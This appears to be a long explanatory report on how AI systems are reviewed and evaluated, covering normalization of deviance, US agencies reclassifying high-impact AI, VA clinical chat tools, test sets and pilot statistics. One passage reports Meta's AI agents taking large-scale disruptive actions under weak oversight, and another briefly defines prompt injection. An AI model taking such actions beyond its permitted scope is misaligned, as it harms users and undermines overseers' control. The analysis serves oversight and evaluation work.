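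Vaughan's explanation would not fit a team that skips a test, records the breach as an exception and runs the test next time, because that team has given in to pressure without changing its standards. Respondents who told Tricentis that pressure from leaders led them to ship untested code seem closer to this case, since they still recognised that the code was untested.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red. He used the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Luu (2015) had already described the same habit in software companies in *Normalization of deviance*, mostly through anecdotes from his own career. But Rehberger's argument concerns a component that developers should treat as untrusted from the start, because its output is unreliable.

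One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Simon Willison, in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asked whether anyone would care about it without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. A record without incidents is poor evidence of safety here, and poorer than it was for the shuttle's O-rings, because attackers choose when to strike. The broadband company might handle 100,000 refund requests without a fraud and then get hundreds of fraudulent ones in the week after somebody posts a working trick online. The 3/*n* rule of thumb doesn't help, because it assumes that future requests will resemble past ones.

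Relying more on a model isn't always over-reliance, though. Teams that remove controls only after repeated attacks on the current version have failed, and restore them if a new version does worse, are responding to evidence. Rehberger's description applies instead to teams whose only reason for removing controls is that nothing has happened yet.

### What reversions miss

He and colleagues found some of the best evidence that a company can review less without an obvious loss of quality. Code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

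The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. This also matters for the quality figures, because splitting changes would have lowered the share of reversals without improving the code.

The flat reversal rate could reflect either a harmless reduction in human review or the early part of a drift. Many of the lost human reviews may have added little, and the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But Rasmussen's theory also predicts a period in which a defence weakens with no visible effect.

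A reversal also happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Developers often write new code to repair the fault instead. A leak of customer data counts as one reversal at most, the same as a misplaced button, and undoing the change doesn't recover the data. If the assistant gives a customer wrong advice, there may be no faulty code change to reverse.

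A steady share can also hide a growing total. If developers reverse 2% of 1,000 changes, they reverse 20. If volume grows 3.1 times and the share stays at 2%, they reverse 62. He and colleagues warned that counting reversals and follow-up fixes does not capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems. They treated their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but did not rule out slower damage.

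Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) drew on internal documents about Meta's attempt to reorganise its work around AI agents. According to TechSpot's summary of the investigation, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while the number of new or improved features reaching users rose 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time employees spent responding to incidents rose 70%. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

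Whether this looks like a decline depends on how incidents are counted. Incidents per code change fell by more than half, incidents per released feature barely moved, and total incidents rose by two-fifths. The total probably matters most to users. An internal post in April said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", which suggests that at least some of the increase came from weak controls. But Meta was also reorganising its teams and cutting staff during 2026, and the figures don't separate the effects of those changes from those of lighter review.

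## Deciding that a system needs no review

A low-risk classification can remove every later review step without anyone breaking a rule. If the broadband company's manager classifies the assistant as a writing aid, the company can launch it without red-teaming or an impact assessment and truthfully report that it followed its own process. An auditor checking the launch against the rules would find nothing wrong unless they re-examined the classification.

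Companies rarely publish their decisions that a system needs no review. US federal agencies have to publish many of theirs in annual inventories of AI uses. The agencies had until 3 April 2026 to finish the safety work on their high-impact systems or stop using them. Several revised their inventories around that date, so outsiders can see some cases in which an agency did the work and some in which it stopped labeling the system high-impact instead.

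### What counts as high-impact

Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the deadline and the test for high-impact AI. Under the test, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on matters such as rights, health, safety, privacy, or a person's access to housing, credit, employment or critical government services.

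OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, detecting fraud against government services and identifying people by their faces in law enforcement. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the test can overturn the presumption by explaining why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the explanation.

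M-25-21 requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use: test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. It requires none of these for other uses, although agencies must still obey privacy and security law.

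Human oversight doesn't by itself take a use out of the high-impact category. But OMB added in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in one of the listed areas without its output being a principal basis for the decision, so the classification can depend on which decision the agency considers. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 benefit claims for signs of fraud and an investigator opens the top 50. The investigator reads each file and reaches an independent conclusion, so the ranking isn't the basis for any finding of fraud, but it is the only reason those 50 people are under investigation and the other 950 aren't.

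Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB's description of AI risk covers AI that "merely informs" a decision. An agency can therefore acknowledge that a use carries risk as OMB describes it and still not be required to follow any of the seven practices.

### Five ways to comply

An agency whose high-impact system lacked some of the practices had five options as the deadline approached:

| Option | What the agency must do | Practices that still apply |
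|---|---|---|
| Finish the work | Carry out and document the missing practices | All seven |
| Stop | Safely discontinue the AI function | None, since nobody is using it |
| Return to a pilot | Limit its scale and duration; have the chief AI officer certify it | All seven, but only "where practicable" |
| Reclassify | Explain in writing why a listed use isn't high-impact | None |
| Obtain a waiver | Have the chief AI officer justify it with a risk assessment of that system | Those the waiver doesn't cover |

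A waiver takes more of senior officials' time than a reclassification, because the chief AI officer has to decide on it personally, report it to OMB and renew it every year. A less senior official can write the case for reclassifying, which OMB sees only on request and which needs no annual renewal. Reclassification also exempts the system from all seven practices at once, so even an agency that wanted to avoid just one of them would usually find it easier.

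The numbers fit that expectation. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Waivers were scarce. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on inquiries to 28 agencies, described only one in use, for the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had labelled that tool as not high-impact anyway. Many of the 110 determinations may be correct, though, and an agency that completes all seven practices doesn't need a waiver.

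Agencies also used the other options. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It changed the status of another four from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, which exempted them. If staff stopped using those four, the deadline worked as OMB intended. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

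The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records-management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services hadn't posted updates when FedScoop published its findings.

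### A missing record or a missing test

More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). This figure measures gaps in records, which may exist because an agency never did a test, did it but didn't report it, or had no field for it in its inventory.

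VA is a good example of the last possibility. It added the risk management sections in the version it posted around the deadline, so all its deployed high-impact uses had previously lacked them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that VA had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in its original 2025 inventory. VA may have been doing much of the work all along, or it may have rushed some of it in March, and the completed fields don't show which.

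A separate tally, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts the answers for all 445 high-impact uses in OMB's combined file. Agencies reported that testing before deployment was established for 45 uses and in progress for 82, and they left the answer blank for 318 (71.5%). The tally's introduction describes blanks like these as silence from "roughly seven in ten agencies", but the percentage is a share of uses, and VA alone has 215 of the 445. Many of the blanks are for pilots and systems still in development, for which agencies didn't have to answer.

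Of the 128 uses with an answer about impact assessments, 37 (29%) had one in place and 91 had one in progress. Only 16 of 128 had an established appeal process, and agencies said an appeal did not apply to another 34. The agencies that answered may not be typical of the rest, but those that reported an assessment "in progress" at least acknowledged that it was unfinished.

If a system is already in use, an unfinished impact assessment is direct evidence that the agency postponed the assessment until after release. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, began using a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. Eight months later, the app's impact assessment was still unfinished and the app had no established fail-safe or appeal process, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported. At the FBI, none of nine high-impact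 uses had a completed impact assessment when MeriTalk looked at the Justice Department's inventory before the deadline.

These counts also depend on agencies reporting correctly whether a system is in use. Homeland Security posted a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version. The January version listed an ICE translation tool as pre-deployment, but the July version gave its start date as June 2025. A count of deployed systems based on the January version would have missed a tool that officers had been using for months.

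The department filled in most of the missing safeguard information in its July inventory, but in two cases it removed some. Ten months after a licence-plate tool became operational, ICE moved it back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased fields it had completed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told FedScoop that CBP had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

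Anyone citing the 85% figure should therefore give its date, because Brookings published it on 15 April, when some agencies had only just posted corrections and others hadn't started. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* changed on 7 April and again on 4 May. OMB's combined file may not include such changes. The tally rebuilt from that file in August still listed two high-impact uses for EPA, which looks like the count before the agency reclassified its records system.

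### The argument over "principal basis"

To find systems whose label had changed, Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 uses that agencies had put in the riskier categories in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight others, including some in health-care billing and diagnosis, were outside the riskier categories in 2024 but labeled high-impact in 2025.

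Most labels stayed the same, and the four-to-one ratio of downgrades to upgrades doesn't prove that agencies were avoiding review, because the rules changed between the two inventories. Brookings described the old standard as covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which sounds broader than the new standard's "principal basis". But FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found the two administrations' definitions fairly similar, with both depending on whether AI was a principal basis for a decision. If FedScoop is right, the new wording explains fewer of the downgrades.

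For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI didn't form "the principal basis" for a decision. That is Brookings' wording. OMB's is "a principal basis", which allows for more than one. If officials apply the test as Brookings words it, they will exempt a tool whose output counts for as much as the official's own reading of the file. OMB's wording would probably cover that tool.

Matching by name also misses systems that an agency has renamed. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed a tool called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions" as safety-impacting. It was meant to read reports about the safety of children who had left the department's care and recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory had a very similar entry, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", for a tool that extracts facts from the reports and checks that they are complete.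 The entry didn't mention prioritizing reports, and HHS determined that the tool wasn't high-impact.

The lower classification makes sense if HHS built a narrower tool, but if staff still use the extracted facts to decide which child's report to read first, the risk has changed less than the description. FedScoop couldn't establish whether staff still use the tool that way, and HHS didn't answer its questions. HHS classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, while VA classified 59% of its uses that way. The gap is suspicious for a health department, but it doesn't show that any particular entry is wrong.

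Homeland Security relied on the same test more heavily. In January it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it determined were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that the tool's outputs were "limited to normalized address data". Although the tool produces addresses rather than decisions, a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

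In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave the most detailed interpretation of the test. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised agencies that AI used to screen résumés or summarise candidates is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The classification depends on what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision, whatever the formal procedure.

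This standard requires more than a human signature, but meeting it reduces the time the tool was bought to save. Suppose an official has 300 applications and needs ten minutes to read each, or 50 hours in all. With AI summaries, the official might spend two minutes on each, or ten hours in all. Most of the 40 hours saved come from not reading the applications, but reading them is what keeps the tool out of the high-impact category. A summary that links each statement to a page in the application could make checking faster, so an official who independently reviews every record could still save some time, though much less than 40 hours.

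An agency also has to find out what its officials do in practice. M-25-21 requires monitoring only for uses that an agency has classified as high-impact. A tool can go unmonitored because officials are expected to check its output, and then nobody has to verify that they do. Kupor partly closes this gap by asking agencies to sample the AI's output for accuracy and to record the official's own conclusion. Those records would let an auditor see whether the official's reasons merely repeat the AI's.

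OPM issued the memorandum because it thought agencies were being "overly cautious" about hiring tools. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the memorandum's clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still not be covered by the safeguards. Both concerns can be valid, since an agency may over-classify a tool that drafts job advertisements and under-classify one that recommends which applicants to reject.

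Friedler suggested asking instead whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to answer. The fraud ranking and the résumé summaries would have needed review under that test. So would many harmless tools, and with the same number of reviewers, either each review would have to be shorter or the queue would grow.

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can challenge a classification from outside the team that wants the tool. Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA) said a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans wasn't high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general disagreed and found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory,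 so no count of blank fields or downgrades would have included it.

### VA's scribe and its chatbots

The most complete public account of a disputed classification concerns VA, which has more high-impact uses in its inventory than any other agency. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), compared three tools that can write notes for a patient's medical record.

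Ambient AI Scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the note. VA classified it as high-impact and applied the corresponding safeguards, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring. The other two, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, are general chat tools that VA allows staff to use with patient information, so a doctor can paste in an appointment transcript and ask for a note. VA didn't classify either tool as high-impact, so neither went through those steps.

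VA took more care over the Scribe than over the two chat tools. The Scribe was still a pilot, and VA might have been able to exempt it from some of the practices, while the chat tools were already available to staff across the department.

To find out how staff used the chat tools, the inspectors looked at an app where employees shared their prompts, the instructions they type into a chat tool. Of 135 prompts, 79 (59%) were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. The prompts show that staff had built the chat tools into clinical work, but not how often they used them that way, because people chose what to share and one prompt may have produced a single note or thousands. VA had no way to measure clinical use.

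VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. VA OIG called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds links to existing pages while a chat tool composes new text. Doctors who follow a link can see who wrote the page, but to discover that a generated note invents a symptom or leaves out an allergy, they have to compare it with the transcript. Homeland Security used a similar analogy in its July inventory when it downgraded a database tool for visa applicants, saying it was an advanced search function.

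The stronger defence of VA's position is that a clinician reads and is responsible for every note, but clinicians also review the Scribe's drafts, and VA classified the Scribe as high-impact. After the inspectors' first warning, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*). If human review were enough to exempt the chat tools, it should have exempted the Scribe as well.

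VA had also listed 215 uses as high-impact and 152 as not, but none as presumed high-impact and then determined not to be. Its inventory therefore gives no sign that anyone applied the presumption about patient care to the chat tools and then concluded they were an exception. VA wasn't avoiding the high-impact label in general, since it gave that label to 59% of its uses. It more likely thought of the chat tools as office software.

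Another reason the leaders gave was that they had put quick access to the tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to cut unnecessary oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG acknowledged that this was consistent with M-25-21, in which OMB told agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation.

But it goes further than OMB did. Vought asked agencies to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of a use. That describes a manager who examines note-writing as a whole and takes responsibility for it. A doctor with ten minutes between patients can check one note but can't find out how often the tool makes mistakes across the department. The headline of FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog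 finds* attributes the haste to clinicians, but the inspectors mainly criticized the leaders who supplied the tools.

The department was poorly placed to notice mistakes. Its patient-safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. That is very weak evidence of how often AI caused a problem, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't tell which records staff had written with it. If a chat tool left an allergy out of a note and a patient then received the wrong drug, the report would probably describe a medication error. The inspectors documented a risk but didn't link the chat tools to harm to any particular patient.

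VA's own safety specialists could have raised this earlier. VA OIG's preliminary warning, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), found that AI leaders hadn't coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use. Two small teams, one with three people, were running the department's health-care AI work through an informal collaboration. The centre had asked in 2025 for an AI category in the reporting system but hadn't received a decision.

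After the warning, VA gave the centre a seat on an AI assessment committee and planned the new reporting category. In May it agreed "in principle" to the inspectors' recommendation to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed. It fully agreed to their other two, which were to consider applying the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to add AI risks to its safety programmes. It aims to complete all three by April 2027, fifteen months after the warning and a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact systems.

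VA's plan includes performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. These would cover much of what the high-impact label requires, but VA hasn't committed to applying the label. Neither tool could search the web during the inspection, but VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

### One tool with many uses

OMB asks agencies to classify uses, but an agency buys or builds a general chat tool once, gives it one label and lets staff find their own uses for it. By 2025 more than three-quarters of the larger agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, an OMB official said in remarks that FedScoop reported. OMB also introduced a separate reporting category for widely used commercial AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. That saves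 agencies from describing the same chatbot dozens of times, but someone reading a list of products is unlikely to learn that doctors are using one of them to write medical notes.

A single risk label doesn't suit every use of Copilot Chat, which can be low-risk in an inspector's office and high-risk in a clinic. The inspectors used it to go through interview transcripts and documents for the VA review, with prompts that colleagues had tested, and then checked the output against the originals. They stated that this use wasn't high-impact because AI wasn't the principal basis for their decisions.

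Judging a tool by its typical use can hide rarer uses that need review. Suppose a hospital's staff send a chat tool 100,000 prompts a day and 2% of them ask for clinical notes. An official who reads 20 random prompts has a two-in-three chance of seeing no requests for clinical notes, and could reasonably conclude that people use the tool for emails and meeting agendas. Yet the tool would be writing 2,000 clinical notes a day, perhaps more than a specialised scribe in a small pilot.

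There is also no obvious moment to reclassify the tool, though moving from emails to medical notes ought to count as a significant modification under OMB's rules and prompt a new assessment. Somebody has to buy, install and announce a purpose-built scribe, and each step gives a reviewer a chance to intervene. But a chat tool's purpose changes when a doctor types a new request, and the developers may never hear of it.

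An agency could classify the whole tool by its riskiest use. Even drafting an agenda would then require a system with an appeal process and specialised training, though OMB wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk. Staff might also turn to public chatbots that the agency can't see. Banning clinical use could also push staff to those chatbots, and it would take away a tool that may save doctors a lot of typing.

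A more workable approach is to treat each common use as a separate system. VA could turn the most frequent requests for clinical notes into a few standard prompts, test those as it tests the Scribe, and restrict the rest. VA OIG recommended something similar, an organised way of refining prompts and testing their error rates. VA would first have to find out which requests are the most frequent, and could start with the shared app, which has 56 prompts for clinical notes. It would also have to keep checking for new uses, because staff will go on inventing them.

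## Evaluation before release

The simplest way to find out how well a system works is to let people try it and say what they think. This is quick and can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but the results of one trial aren't comparable with those of the next. To tell whether this week's version is better than last week's, a team needs a test set, which is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a known good answer or instructions for judging answers.

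### Building a test set

The broadband company could start its test set with the 3,000 drafts its reviewers reread during the pilot, then add old complaints and call transcripts. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, only five had built a test set. Four used existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth started from scratch with correct answers from experts. Teams in several fields followed a similar pattern. They agreed on answers to a small set of questions, collected real users' interactions, and kept adding cases after an expert had reviewed them.

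Real cases contain difficulties that a developer working from the help pages probably wouldn't invent. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used 150 tasks that people with customer-support experience had designed for an imaginary shop selling computer parts. In one, a customer asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spells as a single word. Three models searched for the two-word name, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. In another, a customer wants a refund because a child used their bank card, and mentions in passing that the package has arrived. That detail makes the request a return, and the model missed it. Those models date from 2025 and newer ones may well pass, but real customers create difficulties like these without meaning to.

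The team also has to test the whole assistant rather than rely on the supplier's tests of the model. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, an agent product from the model's developer, Anthropic, but 53.45 in Codex, a rival product from OpenAI. The model was the same, so the 11-point gap came from the software around it.

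Some of the test questions should stay hidden from the developers. If they see every question while they adjust the assistant's instructions, they will fix those answers, and the score will rise faster than the assistant's quality.

### Setting a pass mark

A single average is a poor pass mark because it can hide failure in one area. Suppose the company's test set has 500 questions, 20 of them about ending a contract. An assistant that gets all 20 wrong and the rest right scores 96%. The best agent that Lu and colleagues tested averaged 64, but results by field ranged from 30 in human resources to 62 in technology research.

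The company would do better to set a separate pass mark for each kind of error. It might accept a clumsy explanation of a bill in one answer out of 20, but stop the release if the assistant pays even one refund to a test customer who isn't owed one. It also needs a baseline, because a requirement of 95% is too low if service staff get 99% right, and perhaps needlessly high if they get 90%. Only 39% of the respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

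Teams should agree on the pass mark before anyone has seen a score. Otherwise, a team whose system scores 93% a week before launch can easily persuade itself that 92% was all it needed.

Repeated attempts weaken a pass mark even if nobody changes it. If the pass mark is 95% on 200 questions, an assistant with a true success rate of 93% has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. If the team retries with fresh questions after small changes that improve nothing, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 42%. If the team records only the final score, a reviewer will see only that the assistant passed. Recording the failed attempts takes almost no effort and lets the reviewer ask what changed between them.

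### Who grades the answers

Software can check whether a refund was for the right amount, but the team needs experts or another language model to judge whether a reply leaves out something the customer needed to know. Ritchie and colleagues used a model with detailed grading instructions written by people. For a question about ending a contract, such instructions might require the reply to give the correct end date and fee, and not to promise that the fee will be waived.

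A model can grade thousands of answers overnight, but the team has to know how often the grader is wrong. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 20 contain a serious error. The grading model catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 65 answers, 16 of them bad, and passes 935, four of them bad. An expert who reads only the flagged answers will miss those four. Even if the expert also reads 100 of the passed answers at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is only about 36%.

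Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used a version of this arrangement. The grading model gave each answer a confidence score. Experts read the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample won't catch every error, but over time the team learns from it how far to trust the grader.

In the same study's survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to check their agent's output, 52% used a model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered that question, although the survey covered 86 agents. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share that used human checking at all. It does not by itself show that agents "depend primarily" on human evaluation, which is how Pan and colleagues summarised the result.

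The 74% figure also includes checking after release, for example when an engineer reads an agent's suggested repair and decides whether to carry it out, so it isn't the share of teams that had experts test the agent before launch. When a team relies on its users' checks, the amount of checking grows with every new user, whereas a test set takes about as long to grade for a million customers as for fifty volunteers.

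### When the underlying model changes

Most teams pay to use a model that its supplier keeps replacing. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked with the old one, because developers have fitted the instructions and tests to the old model's behavior. One team ran old models alongside new ones for this reason. In a survey of 27 AI product companies by Lu and colleagues, 63% had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products.

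After updating a model, a team should rerun its whole test set and compare the answers question by question. Suppose the old model gets 940 questions out of 1,000 right and the new one gets 950. The new model may have fixed 60 answers and broken 50 others. If eight of the newly broken answers are about refunds, the update is probably bad despite the better score.

An update also makes the pilot's results out of date, because the clean record is for the old model. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which gives them time to retest. But the supplier sets the deadline when it retires that version, and the customer's team has to fit the retest around the other work it had planned for that month.

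### What a clean pilot proves

The 3/*n* rule of thumb, which put the highest plausible error rate in the broadband company's pilot at one in 1,000, follows from a short calculation. If each interaction fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* interactions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

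(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A pilot with 2,000 clean interactions therefore still allows a failure rate of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the system goes on to handle 50,000 interactions a day, that is 75 failures a day. The number of clean interactions needed to rule out a given rate climbs quickly:

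| Clean interactions in the pilot | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 50,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 75 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

The figure of 75 failures a day is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a pilot can easily miss a failure rate that is well below that limit and still high enough to matter in production. If the system fails on average once in 2,000 interactions, a pilot of 2,000 interactions has a 37% chance of recording no failures, even though production would average 25 a day.

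Even the 0.15% bound depends on assumptions that a move to production tends to break, including that the interactions are independent. Suppose the 2,000 interactions came from 50 volunteers, 40 from each, and the system fails only for people who paste in long email threads. Forty interactions with someone who never does this are hardly more informative than one. In the extreme case, the pilot amounts to 50 trials, and the bound rises to 3/50, or 6%.

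The calculation also assumes that the mix of questions will be the same in production as in the pilot. Call-centre volunteers may never ask how to close the account of a relative who has died. If 1% of production questions are of this kind and the assistant gets a fifth of them wrong, it will make 100 such errors a day, more than the supposed limit of 75 for errors of all kinds.

Finally, reviewers can only count the failures they notice. If they spot half the errors in what they read, the bound doubles to 0.3%, or 150 a day. They will miss nearly all errors of a type they haven't been asked to look for.

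A test set can fill some of these gaps. The company would have to wait for about 30,000 conversations to see 300 questions about bereavement in ordinary traffic, but its staff could write 300 in a few days. If the assistant handles all of them correctly, its failure rate on such questions is plausibly no higher than 1%, or at most about five errors a day. Staff can only write questions for the categories they think of, so the company still needs real users' questions to find the others.

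### Why many teams have no test set

Three-quarters of the teams Pan and colleagues studied had no test set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which a team gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in production and six were still pilots.

Pan and colleagues gave a mostly technical explanation. Regulated fields such as insurance have little public data, and two teams described spending months collecting and labelling examples. A company that builds a different voice agent for each client, with the client's own tools and local dialogue, can't use one test set for all of them. Many tasks also lack a quick way to check whether an answer is right. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a team whose agent prepares insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a claim loses money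 or a patient's treatment is delayed.

None of that is the same as skipping a test to meet a launch date. The practitioners also seemed to care about quality. Technical performance, including reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of survey respondents, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

The two causes are hard to separate, however. If a test set takes four months to build and the launch is in six weeks, the team will launch without one and can truthfully say that it was hard to build. Researchers could distinguish the causes by asking whether the team started building a test set and whether it kept working on it after the launch. Pan and colleagues did not report this. Many teams limited what their agents could do, which makes a missing test set less dangerous.

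The survey by Lu and colleagues is a little more relevant to the question of priorities. Of the 27 companies, seven (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for evaluation and 19 (70.4%) left testing to developers as a side task. With so few companies, the uncertainty around the 25.9% would range from about 13% to 45% even if Lu and colleagues had picked them at random.

A company without explicit criteria can't set a pass mark, so its release decision depends on whether the people making it feel satisfied. That may work for a tool with ten users who all know the developer. The 70.4% is more relevant to erosion, because side tasks are usually dropped first when the main task runs late, and the developer who would do the testing is also trying to finish the product. But Lu and colleagues reported who did the testing, not whether anyone cut it short, so the 70.4% would also include developers who test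 carefully.

### Local checks in hospitals

An American hospital that buys a model to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can rely on the developer's tests or check the predictions against its own patients' records. Some hospitals run a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the predictions. Local checks matter because a model that works well where its developers built it can work badly in a hospital that has different patients or keeps records differently.

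The best-known figures come from an early 2025 *Health Affairs* article by Paige Nong and colleagues, who analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, reported that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The last two figures are shares of the hospitals that used such models, as MedTech Dive made clear.

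According to ONC, the federal office for health information technology, the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their predictive models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical results from the same surveys, and adds that in 2024, 58% of hospitals monitored their models after release.

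Nearly all of the improvement came from hospitals checking more models. The share that had checked at least a few models rose only from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The improvement looks like the opposite of erosion, at least among the hospitals that responded (58% of those surveyed in 2023 and 51% in 2024). But as with the World Economic Forum's surveys, the total can rise even if some hospitals dropped a check.

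In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% that said nobody had. For bias, 21% didn't know. The association asks each hospital to give the form to the person who knows most about its health IT, so a "don't know" is a bad sign. A clinical department may have tested the models without telling the IT staff, but then the IT staff couldn't use the results when a new version arrived.

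Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in knowledge about who had developed the models. The share of hospitals that were unsure rose from 1% to 17% in one year. An increase that large may partly reflect a change in the form or in who filled it in.

Hospitals could also count checks they made long after release. The survey question covers the share of models that "have been evaluated" on the hospital's own data, without specifying when. A hospital that switched on a sepsis model in January and first tested it in December would give the same answer as one that tested it before any doctor saw a prediction. The figures therefore give only an upper limit on how much testing took place before release.

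*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reanalysed the 2024 answers with a somewhat larger group of hospitals. It found that 46.7% had checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, for bias and after release. Another 32.6% had done none of these three checks for most of their models. The paper describes this second group as following none of the practices, which is too harsh, because the group would include a hospital that had tested two of its ten models.
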